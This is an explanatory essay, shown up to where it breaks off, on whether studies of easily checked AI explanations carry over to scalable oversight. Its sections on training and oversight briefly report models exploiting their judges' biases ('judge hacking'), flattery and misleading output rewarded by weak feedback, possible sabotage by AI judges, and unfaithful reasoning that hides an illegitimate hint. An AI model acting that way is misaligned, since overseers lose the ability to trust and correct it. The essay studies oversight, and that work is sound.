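# Do findings on easily checked AI explanations apply to overseeing more capable AI systems?

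## What is a cheap-to-verify explanation, and why might a more capable system be different?

An explanation is anything an AI system presents alongside an answer to support it. A medical system may outline the part of a scan that suggests a tumour, a search assistant may quote the sentence its answer rests on, and a chatbot may add several paragraphs of argument. An explanation is cheap to verify if it greatly reduces the verification cost, which is the time, effort and knowledge a person needs to decide whether the answer is right. Verification, or checking, means judging an answer that has already been given, which is a different task from producing the answer and often an easier one.

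In a few experiments with mazes and photographs, lay people caught more of an AI's mistakes when the explanation made the answer easy to check. This matters for AI safety because developers rely on human judgements to train and supervise systems that now outperform the people judging them on a growing number of tasks. It is unclear whether the finding transfers, because mazes are unusually easy to check, for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

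### Three things an explanation can do

Suppose a person has to decide whether a path connects the entrance of a printed maze to its exit, and an AI system answers "yes". The system could show a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. If the map accurately describes how the system reached its answer, researchers would call it a faithful explanation, but the person still couldn't tell from it whether the maze has a path.

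The system could instead print a fluent paragraph stating that it examined every corridor and is 98% certain. The paragraph would make the answer more persuasive whether or not the answer was right. Or the system could draw a line from the entrance to the exit. The person can follow the line, and if it never crosses a wall, they know the answer is right.

A single explanation can do more than one of these jobs, but it can easily do one without the others. The system might have guessed "yes" from the general look of the maze and then called an ordinary maze-solving program to draw the line. The line would misdescribe how the system reached its answer but would still settle the question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user accepts or rejects a claim by checking what the explanation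 contains, without seeing the model's internal state. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that only make it seem more authoritative.

### The verifiability criterion

The maze example comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). Fok and Weld wanted to account for confusing results on whether explanations help people make decisions. They argue that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They apply this criterion only to settings where an AI makes a recommendation on a particular case and a person makes the final decision. They set aside other uses, such as debugging a model or auditing it for a regulator.

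Fok and Weld argue that a person who sees only the word "yes" must solve the maze alone, trust the system blindly or ignore it. A person who also sees the line can accept the answers that pass the check and solve only the mazes where the line fails. Most explanations that researchers have studied don't allow this kind of check, because they show which features of a case most influenced the model. Such an explanation may occasionally expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld expect this to be rare. A system can be wrong for a credible reason or right for a bad one, so a person who spots a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch.

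An explanation's format does not determine whether it is easy to verify. If a question-answering system highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. But when a system that classifies film reviews highlights the phrases that made it label a review positive, the reader learns little about whether the label is correct, because the reviewer may criticize the film in the next paragraph.

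Verifiability also comes in degrees. A line covering 90% of the route would still save most of the work. A line through a wall shows only that this line is wrong, since some other path may exist. Fok and Weld also consider the harder question of which of three exits is nearest to the entrance. One line to the recommended exit would hardly help, but they conjecture that the shortest paths to all three exits would. This seems right only if the person can assume that each path really is the shortest. They can easily compare the three lengths, but they can't see from the drawing whether the system left out a quicker route to one of the exits it rejected.

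On Fok and Weld's account, faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single isolated decision. They point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct the justification afterwards. The justification is unfaithful to the thinking that produced the answer, but a listener can still use it if they can verify it. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be completely faithful, but no one could use it to verify a particular prediction.

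This argument is restricted to a single decision, but someone supervising a system usually cares about its next thousand answers. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help a person learn over time what a system can and cannot do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats unfaithful reasoning as a safety problem for this reason. It mentions language models that presented a logical argument for an answer they had chosen from an illegitimate hint, such as the correct option always being "B". Checking the answer would not have revealed that they used the hint. The case for setting faithfulness aside is therefore good when a person only needs to know whether an answer is right, but much weaker when they need to know whether they can rely on the system.

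### Overreliance and complementary performance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. It is usually measured as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, so researchers need to know the correct answers, or ground truth. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also counts handing over decisions that a person should have kept. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) count only the harm that the assistance adds, measured as how much more often people err with the AI's help than without it on cases where the AI is wrong. This is stricter than the simple share, which also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Underreliance is the opposite failing, rejecting or ignoring an AI that is right.

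Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions. A rater who accepts every answer without reading anything scores 90% but catches no errors. To correct for this, they divide the cases into four groups, by whether the model's answer is right and whether the rater judges it correctly without the explanation, and then average the rater's accuracy with the explanation across the groups. The rater who accepts everything scores 1 in the two groups where the model is right and 0 in the two where it is wrong, for an average of 0.5, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

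Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld illustrate it with an image-labelling task that has 1,000 possible labels. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise does the work herself. The pair should then reach

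0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82,

or 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, should reach 55% by the same method. Even a very poor AI is worth having if checking it is perfect and free. The sum does assume that the AI's successes are spread evenly over easy and hard images. If the AI succeeded only on images that Avery would have labelled correctly anyway, she would stay at 80%.

Avery and Blake both rarely accept a wrong answer, yet their results are far apart, so low overreliance does not guarantee a good team. Fok and Weld also object to scoring reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is the better bet, and it seems odd to call that inappropriate on the one occasion in 100,000 when the AI is wrong. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

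This is persuasive for decision support, but it creates a problem for oversight. The best policy towards a much stronger system could be to accept everything it produces, and a person who does that is not overseeing it. Fok and Weld similarly say it is naive to think that the human provides meaningful oversight when explanations improve results only by inducing blind trust in a superior AI.

### Why training depends on human judgements

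Developers use human judgements to shape what a system does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use this indirect method because a formula for good behaviour on a complex task is very hard to write down, but people can often recognise a good output. RLHF therefore depends on a generator–verifier gap, meaning that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it.

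Some tasks need fewer human judgements because a computer can check the result, either by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running a program against a set of tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that each new task of this kind still needs a known answer or a test. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no single correct result, so training on them relies on human preferences or on learned evaluators that stand in for those preferences.

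A mistake by an overseer (the person or weaker model that judges a system's output) does more harm than a mistake in a single decision, such as a doctor accepting a wrong diagnosis. An overseer who approves wrong answers during training rewards whatever made them acceptable, and the system will produce more of it. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that looks good on the surface, including misleading information and flattery. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for a system learning to exploit its judge's biases. A good check resists this pressure. For example, a path that crosses a maze wall is visibly wrong however much the system has been trained, whereas a persuasive paragraph can be wrong without the overseer noticing.

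Scalable oversight is the field that tries to keep supervision reliable as AI systems improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems, through labels, reward signals or critiques, when those systems may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also discusses an earlier definition, which concerned making effective use of limited human oversight. In that case, a person may be able to judge each output but have too many to check. Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" to avoid confusing the two problems. The concern here is people's ability to judge outputs rather than the number they have to judge.

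These methods are still largely at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier developer using them in production, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes developers using AI systems internally to oversee other AI systems. Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved even if AI judges become more accurate, because people may keep some complementary skills, an AI judge might sabotage the process, and human judgement is by definition correct on questions of what humans want.

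### Three differences from the maze

The person checking the maze has several advantages that an overseer may lack. One is that the check requires little expertise. Verification always takes some knowledge of the task, but for a maze it is enough to know that paths may not cross walls. To use a highlighted region on a prostate scan, a person needs to know where the prostate is and what a dark patch may indicate, so the highlight could save a radiologist time but be no help to anyone else. Experts may also gain less from explanations than lay people do, because they would have caught the error anyway.

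The system's advantage over the checker is a separate matter, since it depends on both of them. An AI that solves mazes is mainly faster than the checker, who could solve the same maze in ten minutes. A more capable system may have knowledge the checker lacks, follow chains of reasoning the checker cannot, or argue better. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) expect the eventual gap between people and superhuman AI to cover mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge.

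Finally, the maze on the page contains everything a person needs to judge the answer. Tasks vary a great deal in this respect. A claim about Einstein's birthplace does not contain its own proof, but the checker can look it up. A prediction that a prisoner will reoffend is harder to check, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance, and no explanation could make it fully verifiable.

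Fok and Weld draw on a similar list from research on human groups. In 1980, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos set out four conditions for one member of a group to demonstrate a correct answer to the others. The group must share a language or a mathematical system, and must have enough information to solve the problem. The members who cannot solve it must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. The conditions on information and recognition correspond closely to the contents of the input and the checker's expertise. The condition on the solver fits less well, because it describes someone who has the right answer and wants to share it. An overseer must also consider that a capable system may have the wrong answer and gain from having it accepted.

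These differences can occur separately. A radiologist may check a program that is no better than she is. A mathematician may check a proof by a far stronger system with every step visible. Someone may have to judge a claim about a story they have not read, but that gap disappears once they have access to the story.

Studies of oversight also differ in how they create the gap between the overseer and the AI. Many use debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Kenton and colleagues observe that earlier work on debates between language models had mostly limited the judge artificially, by hiding a text and allowing only short quotations from it. They added tasks in which everyone sees the same question but the judge is a weaker model. Carro and colleagues also hide no text. They use non-expert people or weaker models to judge a strong model, and estimate the gap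 from benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. Bowman and colleagues recommend "sandwiching", which places the model between non-experts who must supervise it and experts who know more than it does. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did.

A study may therefore change only one of the three things and leave the others as they were in the maze. Success with a hidden text is encouraging for cases where the overseer lacks a document, but it is much weaker evidence about an overseer who has every document and cannot follow the argument.

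## What did the maze and image-label studies show?

The evidence that easily checked explanations help people catch AI errors comes mainly from two sets of experiments with paid online participants. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked people whether an AI had labelled a photograph correctly. The maze results are fairly strong, but the photograph results are weaker than they first appear because people who saw the more detailed explanation rejected more correct labels as well as more incorrect ones.

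### Why people accept answers they could check

Most earlier experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers blamed biases in human thinking. An explanation might increase trust whatever it contains, or people might fix on the first answer they see. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people instead choose, not always consciously, between two strategies. They can rely on the AI, which takes no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. Or they can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, which takes effort but is more likely to give the right result. On this cost-benefit model, people choose whichever strategy seems to offer more benefit for the effort it takes.

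A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a right answer is worth B to someone who believes the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 0.8B on average. Checking every answer and correcting the mistakes earns B, less the cost of the effort, c. Checking is worthwhile only if

B − c > 0.8B, or c < 0.2B.

An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering c, but it has to be much easier to check than the task is to do. In one earlier experiment, people answered reading-comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why the explanation did not help. If the task is very easy, c is already low, so an explanation can't lower it much. The model therefore predicts that explanations help most when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. It also predicts that larger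 rewards reduce overreliance, because they raise B.

By the same calculation, if the AI is right 99% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if c is below 0.01B. People overseeing a more accurate system will therefore bother to check only if checking takes less effort, unless someone rewards them specifically for finding errors. The maze experiments did not test this because the simulated AI's accuracy stayed close to 80%.

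### The maze task

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which was the true one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers chose mazes because they require no specialist knowledge and make it easy to vary the difficulty and the form of the explanation. The easy, medium and hard mazes were grids of 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares. To check the difficulty, the researchers had six people try the mazes without help. They then dropped any easy maze that someone got wrong and any medium or hard maze that everyone got right.

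The researchers simulated the AI by writing its answers themselves. They knew the true exits and made 80% of the answers right. This was close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot tests, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI or to ignore it.

Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. People with easy and medium mazes did 30 mazes, including six where the AI was wrong, and people with hard mazes did 15. The researchers never told participants how accurate the AI was.

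The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the exit that the AI suggested, and half also saw a highlighted path to it. Without the path, people accepted far more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. In hard mazes, the path clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in hard mazes were nearly six times as high without the path as with it (95% interval about 2.4 to 16). In an exploratory analysis, the path also improved people's overall accuracy in hard mazes.

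Vasconcelos and colleagues detected no effect of the path on overreliance in easy or medium mazes. They had predicted this for easy mazes and count the prediction as confirmed, but the estimate is so imprecise that the path could have reduced overreliance there by as much as it did in hard mazes. They had expected a reduction in medium mazes, and the estimate is in that direction, though the interval includes no effect. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough, but it is just as likely that the study was too small to detect a moderate benefit. They also report no direct test of whether the path helped more in larger mazes, so the claim that explanations help *only* with hard tasks is less secure than the finding that this one helped in hard mazes.

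### Making the same path harder or easier to check

In the second study, another 170 people received the path as written directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. People given the directions accepted more wrong answers in medium and hard mazes than people who saw the line. In exploratory comparisons, the written directions were no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty.

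This is the best evidence in the series that the effort of checking an explanation matters, because both groups received the same path and only the effort needed to check it differed. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with people from the first study, so they did not randomly assign participants to the two versions, which weakens the comparison.

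The third, exploratory study tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible in hard mazes. Sixteen people saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall. This design was clearly better than showing no path, but not clearly better than the ordinary line. Another 15 people saw a path that continued through the wall but turned blue, and none of them accepted a wrong answer (0% overreliance).

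Fifteen people judged three wrong answers each, which gives only 45 judgements. Even if people generally accepted 5% of wrong answers, a set of 45 independent judgements would contain no accepted wrong answers about one time in ten. With the blue line, a program has to detect that the path has broken the rules before it can change the colour, so it could have rejected the answer without asking anyone. Vasconcelos and colleagues reasonably conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI they *know* is wrong. The ordinary line is a better test of whether people will check an answer themselves, and people who saw it still accepted some wrong answers.

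### Paying people to be careful

The fourth study tested the benefit side of the model. Its 114 participants solved hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Half of the participants also saw the highlighted path, which made answers easier to check and, in this task, had a much bigger effect than the bonus. If the effects are read as log-odds, removing the path multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 12, while cutting the bonus from $0.50 to $0.01 multiplied them by about 2.5.

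The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Each of the 76 participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and 50 credits for a maze that also had an explanation. The next offer for the explanation fell to 25 credits if they chose it and rose to 75 if they refused it. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 showed how much they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, with 100 credits worth ten cents at most, but people placed the most value on explanations that saved them the most work.

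### How far the maze results reach

Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a path that went through a wall, so a participant who followed the path carefully could catch every error. The wall crossings were partly the researchers' choice, since they wanted to study "perfect" explanations, but they also follow from the task, because no legal path leads to a wrong exit and any complete path to one must cross a wall. The AI also never suggested the right exit with a faulty path, so participants never had to decide what to do when the answer was right and the explanation was wrong.

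Vasconcelos and colleagues first planned two studies of the idea on a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted. The effect did not seem large, so they stopped early and did not publish the figures. They think that even five paragraphs were too easy because people could skim for key words, which many participants said they had done. This explanation fits the cost-benefit model, but they reached it after seeing the result, and they then chose the maze task because it suited the theory.

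They also acknowledge that the stakes were low and that some participants enjoyed the puzzles. In pilots, small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, affected the results. Professionals may weigh the time and effort differently. The researchers mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Helena Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to check than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

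### Matching parts of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues did build some for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a photograph. They used photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects and animals, and from CUB, which covers 200 bird species.

Their programs label a new photograph by comparing it with labelled photographs from the training data. Each program first finds the 50 training photographs that look most similar overall. It then divides each photograph into a 7×7 grid and pairs up patches that look alike, ideally a beak with a beak or a wing with a wing. It ranks the 50 photographs again using only the five best pairs in each, and chooses the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five training photographs that have the chosen label, with boxes marking the matching patches. The two programs, EMD-Corr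 and CHM-Corr, pair the patches differently. EMD-Corr compares every patch in one photograph with every patch in the other, while CHM-Corr uses a separate neural network to find each patch's counterpart and then scores how similar the two are.

The researchers compared these explanations with three alternatives. Some participants saw only a label and a confidence score from ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Others saw similar photographs chosen by kNN, a simpler program that compares whole images. A third group saw the photographs from EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr without the boxes.

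About 60 lay users tested each method on each collection. To take part, they had to get a perfect score on a short qualifying test. Before each trial, they saw reference photographs of the category that the AI had chosen, three for ImageNet and six for birds. They then saw the new photograph with the AI's label, its confidence and any explanation, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. Exactly half the labels were wrong, so someone who always said yes would score 50%.

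Nguyen and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people rejected labels. Half the labels were wrong, so the share of wrong labels that people rejected equals the accuracy plus the rejection rate, minus 50 percentage points. For CHM-Corr on birds, this is 69.72 + 33.73 − 50 = 53.45%. The table uses this method for every group, with results rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| What people saw | Birds: wrong labels rejected | Birds: right labels accepted | Birds: overall | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: overall |
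|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only (ResNet-50) | 41% | 90% | 66% | 71% | 92% | 82% |
| Similar photographs (kNN) | 33% | 96% | 65% | 56% | 95% | 76% |
| EMD-Corr photographs, no boxes | 35% | 93% | 64% | 60% | 95% | 78% |
| EMD-Corr photographs with boxes | 50% | 85% | 68% | 64% | 94% | 79% |
| CHM-Corr photographs, no boxes | 39% | 93% | 66% | 59% | 97% | 78% |
| CHM-Corr photographs with boxes | 53% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 77% |

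For birds, both kinds of boxes produced a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy over every alternative. People also caught many more errors with the boxes, but they still accepted about half of the wrong labels. On ImageNet, adding the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best.

### Better judgement or more caution?

The boxes also led people to reject more correct bird labels. Before seeing the boxes, participants accepted more than 90% of correct labels but also more than 60% of wrong ones. When half the labels are wrong, anything that makes overly accepting participants more suspicious will raise their score, even if they are no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

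Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two effects. It measures how well people discriminate with a score called d′:

d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of right labels rejected),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For CHM-Corr on birds, d′ comes to about 1.17 both with and without the boxes. For EMD-Corr it is about 1.04 with them and 1.09 without. These are rough figures, because they use averages over many people and photographs, which could hide a small improvement. But they suggest that the boxes mainly made people more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues consider something similar themselves. They suggest that people may have lost confidence in the AI when the boxes fell on background or other uninformative parts of a picture.

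The value of extra caution depends on how common errors are. CHM-Corr labels about 83% of the bird photographs correctly. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, for every 100 labels the boxes would lead them to catch two or three more errors but also to reject five or six more correct labels. That may be worthwhile where missing an error would do serious harm, but it would lower overall accuracy.

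Nguyen and colleagues also offer a more favourable explanation. Photographs that resemble the new one as a whole tend to look convincing even when the label is wrong, whereas matching by patches finds a more varied set, which gives people more evidence against a wrong label. In one case, both kNN and CHM-Corr mislabelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN photographs accepted the label, and all three who saw the CHM-Corr explanation rejected it. This can explain why kNN users caught the fewest errors, but not the effect of adding boxes, because the same program chose the photographs for people with and without boxes.

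The boxes were little help with species that look alike. When CHM-Corr mistook great grey shrikes for loggerhead shrikes, 20 users accepted the wrong label when shown the boxes, and 19 accepted it without them. A bird of the wrong species can easily have a matching beak, wing and tail, whereas a wrong exit in a maze can't have a legal path. To reject the match, a person has to know which small difference separates the two species, and the boxes may not mark it.

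Comparisons between different classifiers are harder to interpret. The researchers drew a separate sample of right and wrong labels for each one, so users of different classifiers judged different mistakes. If ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet were more obvious, its users would have done better for that reason alone. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The confidence scores also aren't equivalent, because ResNet-50 calculates a probability and the other programs count how many of the 20 closest photographs share the chosen label. Comparing results with and without boxes for the same classifier avoids both problems.

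### Did people and the AI do better together?

Nguyen and colleagues also report complementary performance. They did not get this result by asking people to judge every label. They estimated what would happen if the system automatically accepted labels above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the system would handle 88.5% of the photographs with 89.15% accuracy, and people would judge the other 11.5% with 84.62% accuracy:

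0.885 × 89.15% + 0.115 × 84.62% = 88.63%.

Accepting everything above the confidence threshold and rejecting everything below it, without human review, would give 86.11% accuracy. Averaged over four classifiers, adding people improved accuracy by 2.11 points on ImageNet and 0.02 points on birds. The most accurate team in both collections used ResNet-50, which gave no explanation. The gain therefore came from sending people the cases where the AI was unsure, and it did not require explanations.

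Even that gain is uncertain. Half of all labels in the experiment were wrong, so the low-confidence ImageNet labels that people judged for ResNet-50 included 408 wrong ones and only 47 right ones. In ordinary use, more than a third of such labels would be right, and people's accuracy on that mixture could be higher or lower than 84.62%.

### The wider record

Fok and Weld put both experiments in a table of earlier research to support their argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The table has 29 entries from 25 papers. In 21 entries, including studies of income prediction, fake reviews, reoffending and sepsis treatment, the explanation did not enable verification and the team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five entries, the explanation enabled verification and the team outperformed both. These are the maze study, two studies of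 factual questions, and two in which people questioned a language model interactively.

The remaining three entries have a star, which means the team seemed to do better than either member alone, but also did so without the explanations. One is the image-classification study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Fok and Weld list under "Taesiri et al."; Giang Nguyen and Mohammad Reza Taesiri contributed equally to it. Fok and Weld describe its explanation as nearest neighbours and mark it as not enabling verification.

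The two papers therefore seem to disagree about whether matching patches make an answer checkable, partly because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that people rejected more wrong bird labels when they saw the boxes. Fok and Weld ask whether a person can establish that a label is right, and whether the explanation is what made the team better. The star is justified, since the best teams had no explanation. "Nearest neighbours" leaves out the boxes, which were the new part of the method, but the boxes do not change the verdict much. Matching patches can give someone a reason to doubt a label when the match is bad, but they do not prove that a label is right. Fok and Weld accept elsewhere in their paper that such explanations can expose mistakes, citing the same study as an example of explanations that revealed an AI's errors.

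The striking pattern in the table is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Fok and Weld were arguing for the theory that the table supports when they judged which explanations enabled verification, and they describe no independent check of those judgements. Some are debatable. For example, they count an interactive conversation about a long text as enabling verification, but not written arguments about a long document. The studies also used different tasks, and this alone could account for much of the pattern, because an answer to a trivia question is easier to check than a prediction about reoffending, whatever the explanation. The maze entry is also generous to the theory, because Vasconcelos and colleagues compared people with and without explanations but had no separate group who solved the test mazes alone. Their second study is better evidence for the theory, because it varied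 how hard the explanation was to check and kept the task the same.

### What the two designs had in common

Both experiments used lay people and showed them the evidence. The researchers already knew the correct answer to every question. The AI's answers were often wrong, about one in five for the mazes and one in two for the photographs, so people had good reason to stay alert. Someone supervising a system that errs once in a thousand answers would have much less reason to.

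The bird task was somewhat closer to the harder problem of overseeing a system that knows more than the people checking it. Most people can't name 200 bird species, and the classifiers were right about 83% to 86% of the time. When people saw photographs without boxes, they caught about 60% of the errors on ImageNet but fewer than 40% on birds. The reference pictures evidently did not make up for people's lack of knowledge about what to look for.

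Neither experiment involved an AI that was rewarded when people accepted its answers. The researchers drew the maze paths, and the image programs chose image patches by similarity and were not trained on what users found convincing. The people who accepted half of the wrong bird labels were therefore misled by explanations that nobody had designed to persuade them.

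## When is checking an answer easier than finding one?

People in the maze experiments could follow a path much faster than they could find one. Fok and Weld compare this with NP problems in computer science. In an NP problem, every correct "yes" answer has a certificate, which is extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly.

One example is a colouring puzzle. The task is to colour a set of points, some of them joined by lines, using only three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 50 points there are 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³. But to check a finished colouring, you only have to look at each line once and confirm that its two ends are different colours. The colouring is a certificate that the puzzle can be solved. A highlighted path through a maze is also a certificate, and the time it takes to check is proportional to its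 length.

Complexity theory describes how running time grows as problems get larger, and it is only a rough guide to how much work an explanation saves a particular person. The colouring puzzle is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, but a maze is easy for a computer. A program can spread out from the entrance and mark each square it reaches, so a 50×50 maze takes at most 2,500 visits. Seeing the path still helps people, because they search slowly and lose their place.

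Fok and Weld also wrote in 2023 that solving an NP-complete problem likely takes exponential time. This turned out to be wrong for one standard example, 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that mention at most three variables each. In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic gave a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c. The colouring puzzle can also be solved faster this way, because a puzzle with n points can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with 3n variables.

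Finding an answer may still be much harder than checking one. For example, a running time of 2^√n would fit Anthropic's description but grow faster than any fixed power of n. No one has proved whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which is known as the P versus NP question.

### What one path leaves open

Fok and Weld call the maze check one-sided, because an illegal path does not prove that the maze has no way out. A system could prove that with a different certificate, by highlighting an unbroken wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit. For the colouring puzzle, nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove the answer "no" for every set of points that needs more than three colours, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

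A single path also doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. A system could prove this by numbering every square, starting with 0 at the entrance, so that the numbers on neighbouring open squares never differ by more than 1. No route could then reach an exit in fewer steps than the number on it. But the person would have to inspect the whole maze to check the numbering, which is about as much work as solving it, so the proof would save them little effort.

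Most decisions that researchers have studied come with nothing like a certificate. A plausible reason can support a wrong answer, and some outcomes are partly random. Fok and Weld imagine an AI predicting that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay. If one repays and the other defaults, no explanation based on the applications could have distinguished them. A checker can at most establish that the prediction was reasonable given the evidence.

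### What the checker has to know

Laughlin and Adamopoulos set four conditions for demonstrating an answer to a group. When the solver is a highly capable AI, the hardest to meet is that the listeners must know enough to recognise a solution. Fok and Weld describe later work by Laughlin and Alan Ellis, in which a group solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it. When answers were less demonstrable, more members had to agree. In what Laughlin called judgmental tasks, such as aesthetic choices, a group can reach a consensus but nobody can prove it correct.

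This is encouraging for oversight, since an AI could be the one member who knows. But how encouraging it is depends on how much a person must know to recognise a correct answer. A person can check a colouring if they know one short rule. To check a proof that cites an unfamiliar theorem, they need to know whether the theorem exists, what it assumes and whether those assumptions hold in the proof. That may be most of what they would have needed to know to write the proof themselves.

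### What perfect checking is worth

Avery and Blake, the two imaginary image labellers, worked with an AI that was right 10% of the time. The general formula behind their results is

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)h,

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. Like the original example, it assumes perfect checking and AI mistakes that are no harder for the person than other cases. Compared with the person alone, the team gains a(1 − h). Compared with the AI alone, it gains (1 − a)h.

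| | AI alone (a) | Person alone (h) | Team | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Blake | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A strong AI and a weak overseer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.005 |

In the last row, perfect checking adds only half a percentage point to the AI's accuracy, because the overseer can rarely replace a wrong answer with a right one. Checking is therefore nearly worthless if the team must answer every question, but it helps if the overseer can withhold answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they could release the 900 right ones and withhold the 100 wrong ones, even though they could correct only five of those. When the system is much stronger than the person, checking is mainly useful for identifying which answers not to act on and, during training, which answers not to reward.

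The distinction matters more when checking is imperfect. People who saw the matching boxes on bird photographs rejected about 53% of wrong labels and accepted about 86% of right ones. An overseer who checked the strong AI's 1,000 answers equally well would release 774 right answers and 47 wrong ones, so 94% of the released answers would be right, up from 90% without checking. They would also withhold 126 right answers. If they replaced everything they withheld with their own attempts, the number of right answers would fall from 900 to about 783. An overseer this weak should withhold the answers they reject or send them to someone else, and should almost never replace them with their own.

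### The dispute over the generator–verifier gap

Researchers disagree about how often checking an answer is easier than finding one. Jan Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it usually is. At the time, he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He was defending a plan to have AI systems do most of this research while people focused on evaluating it, which saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

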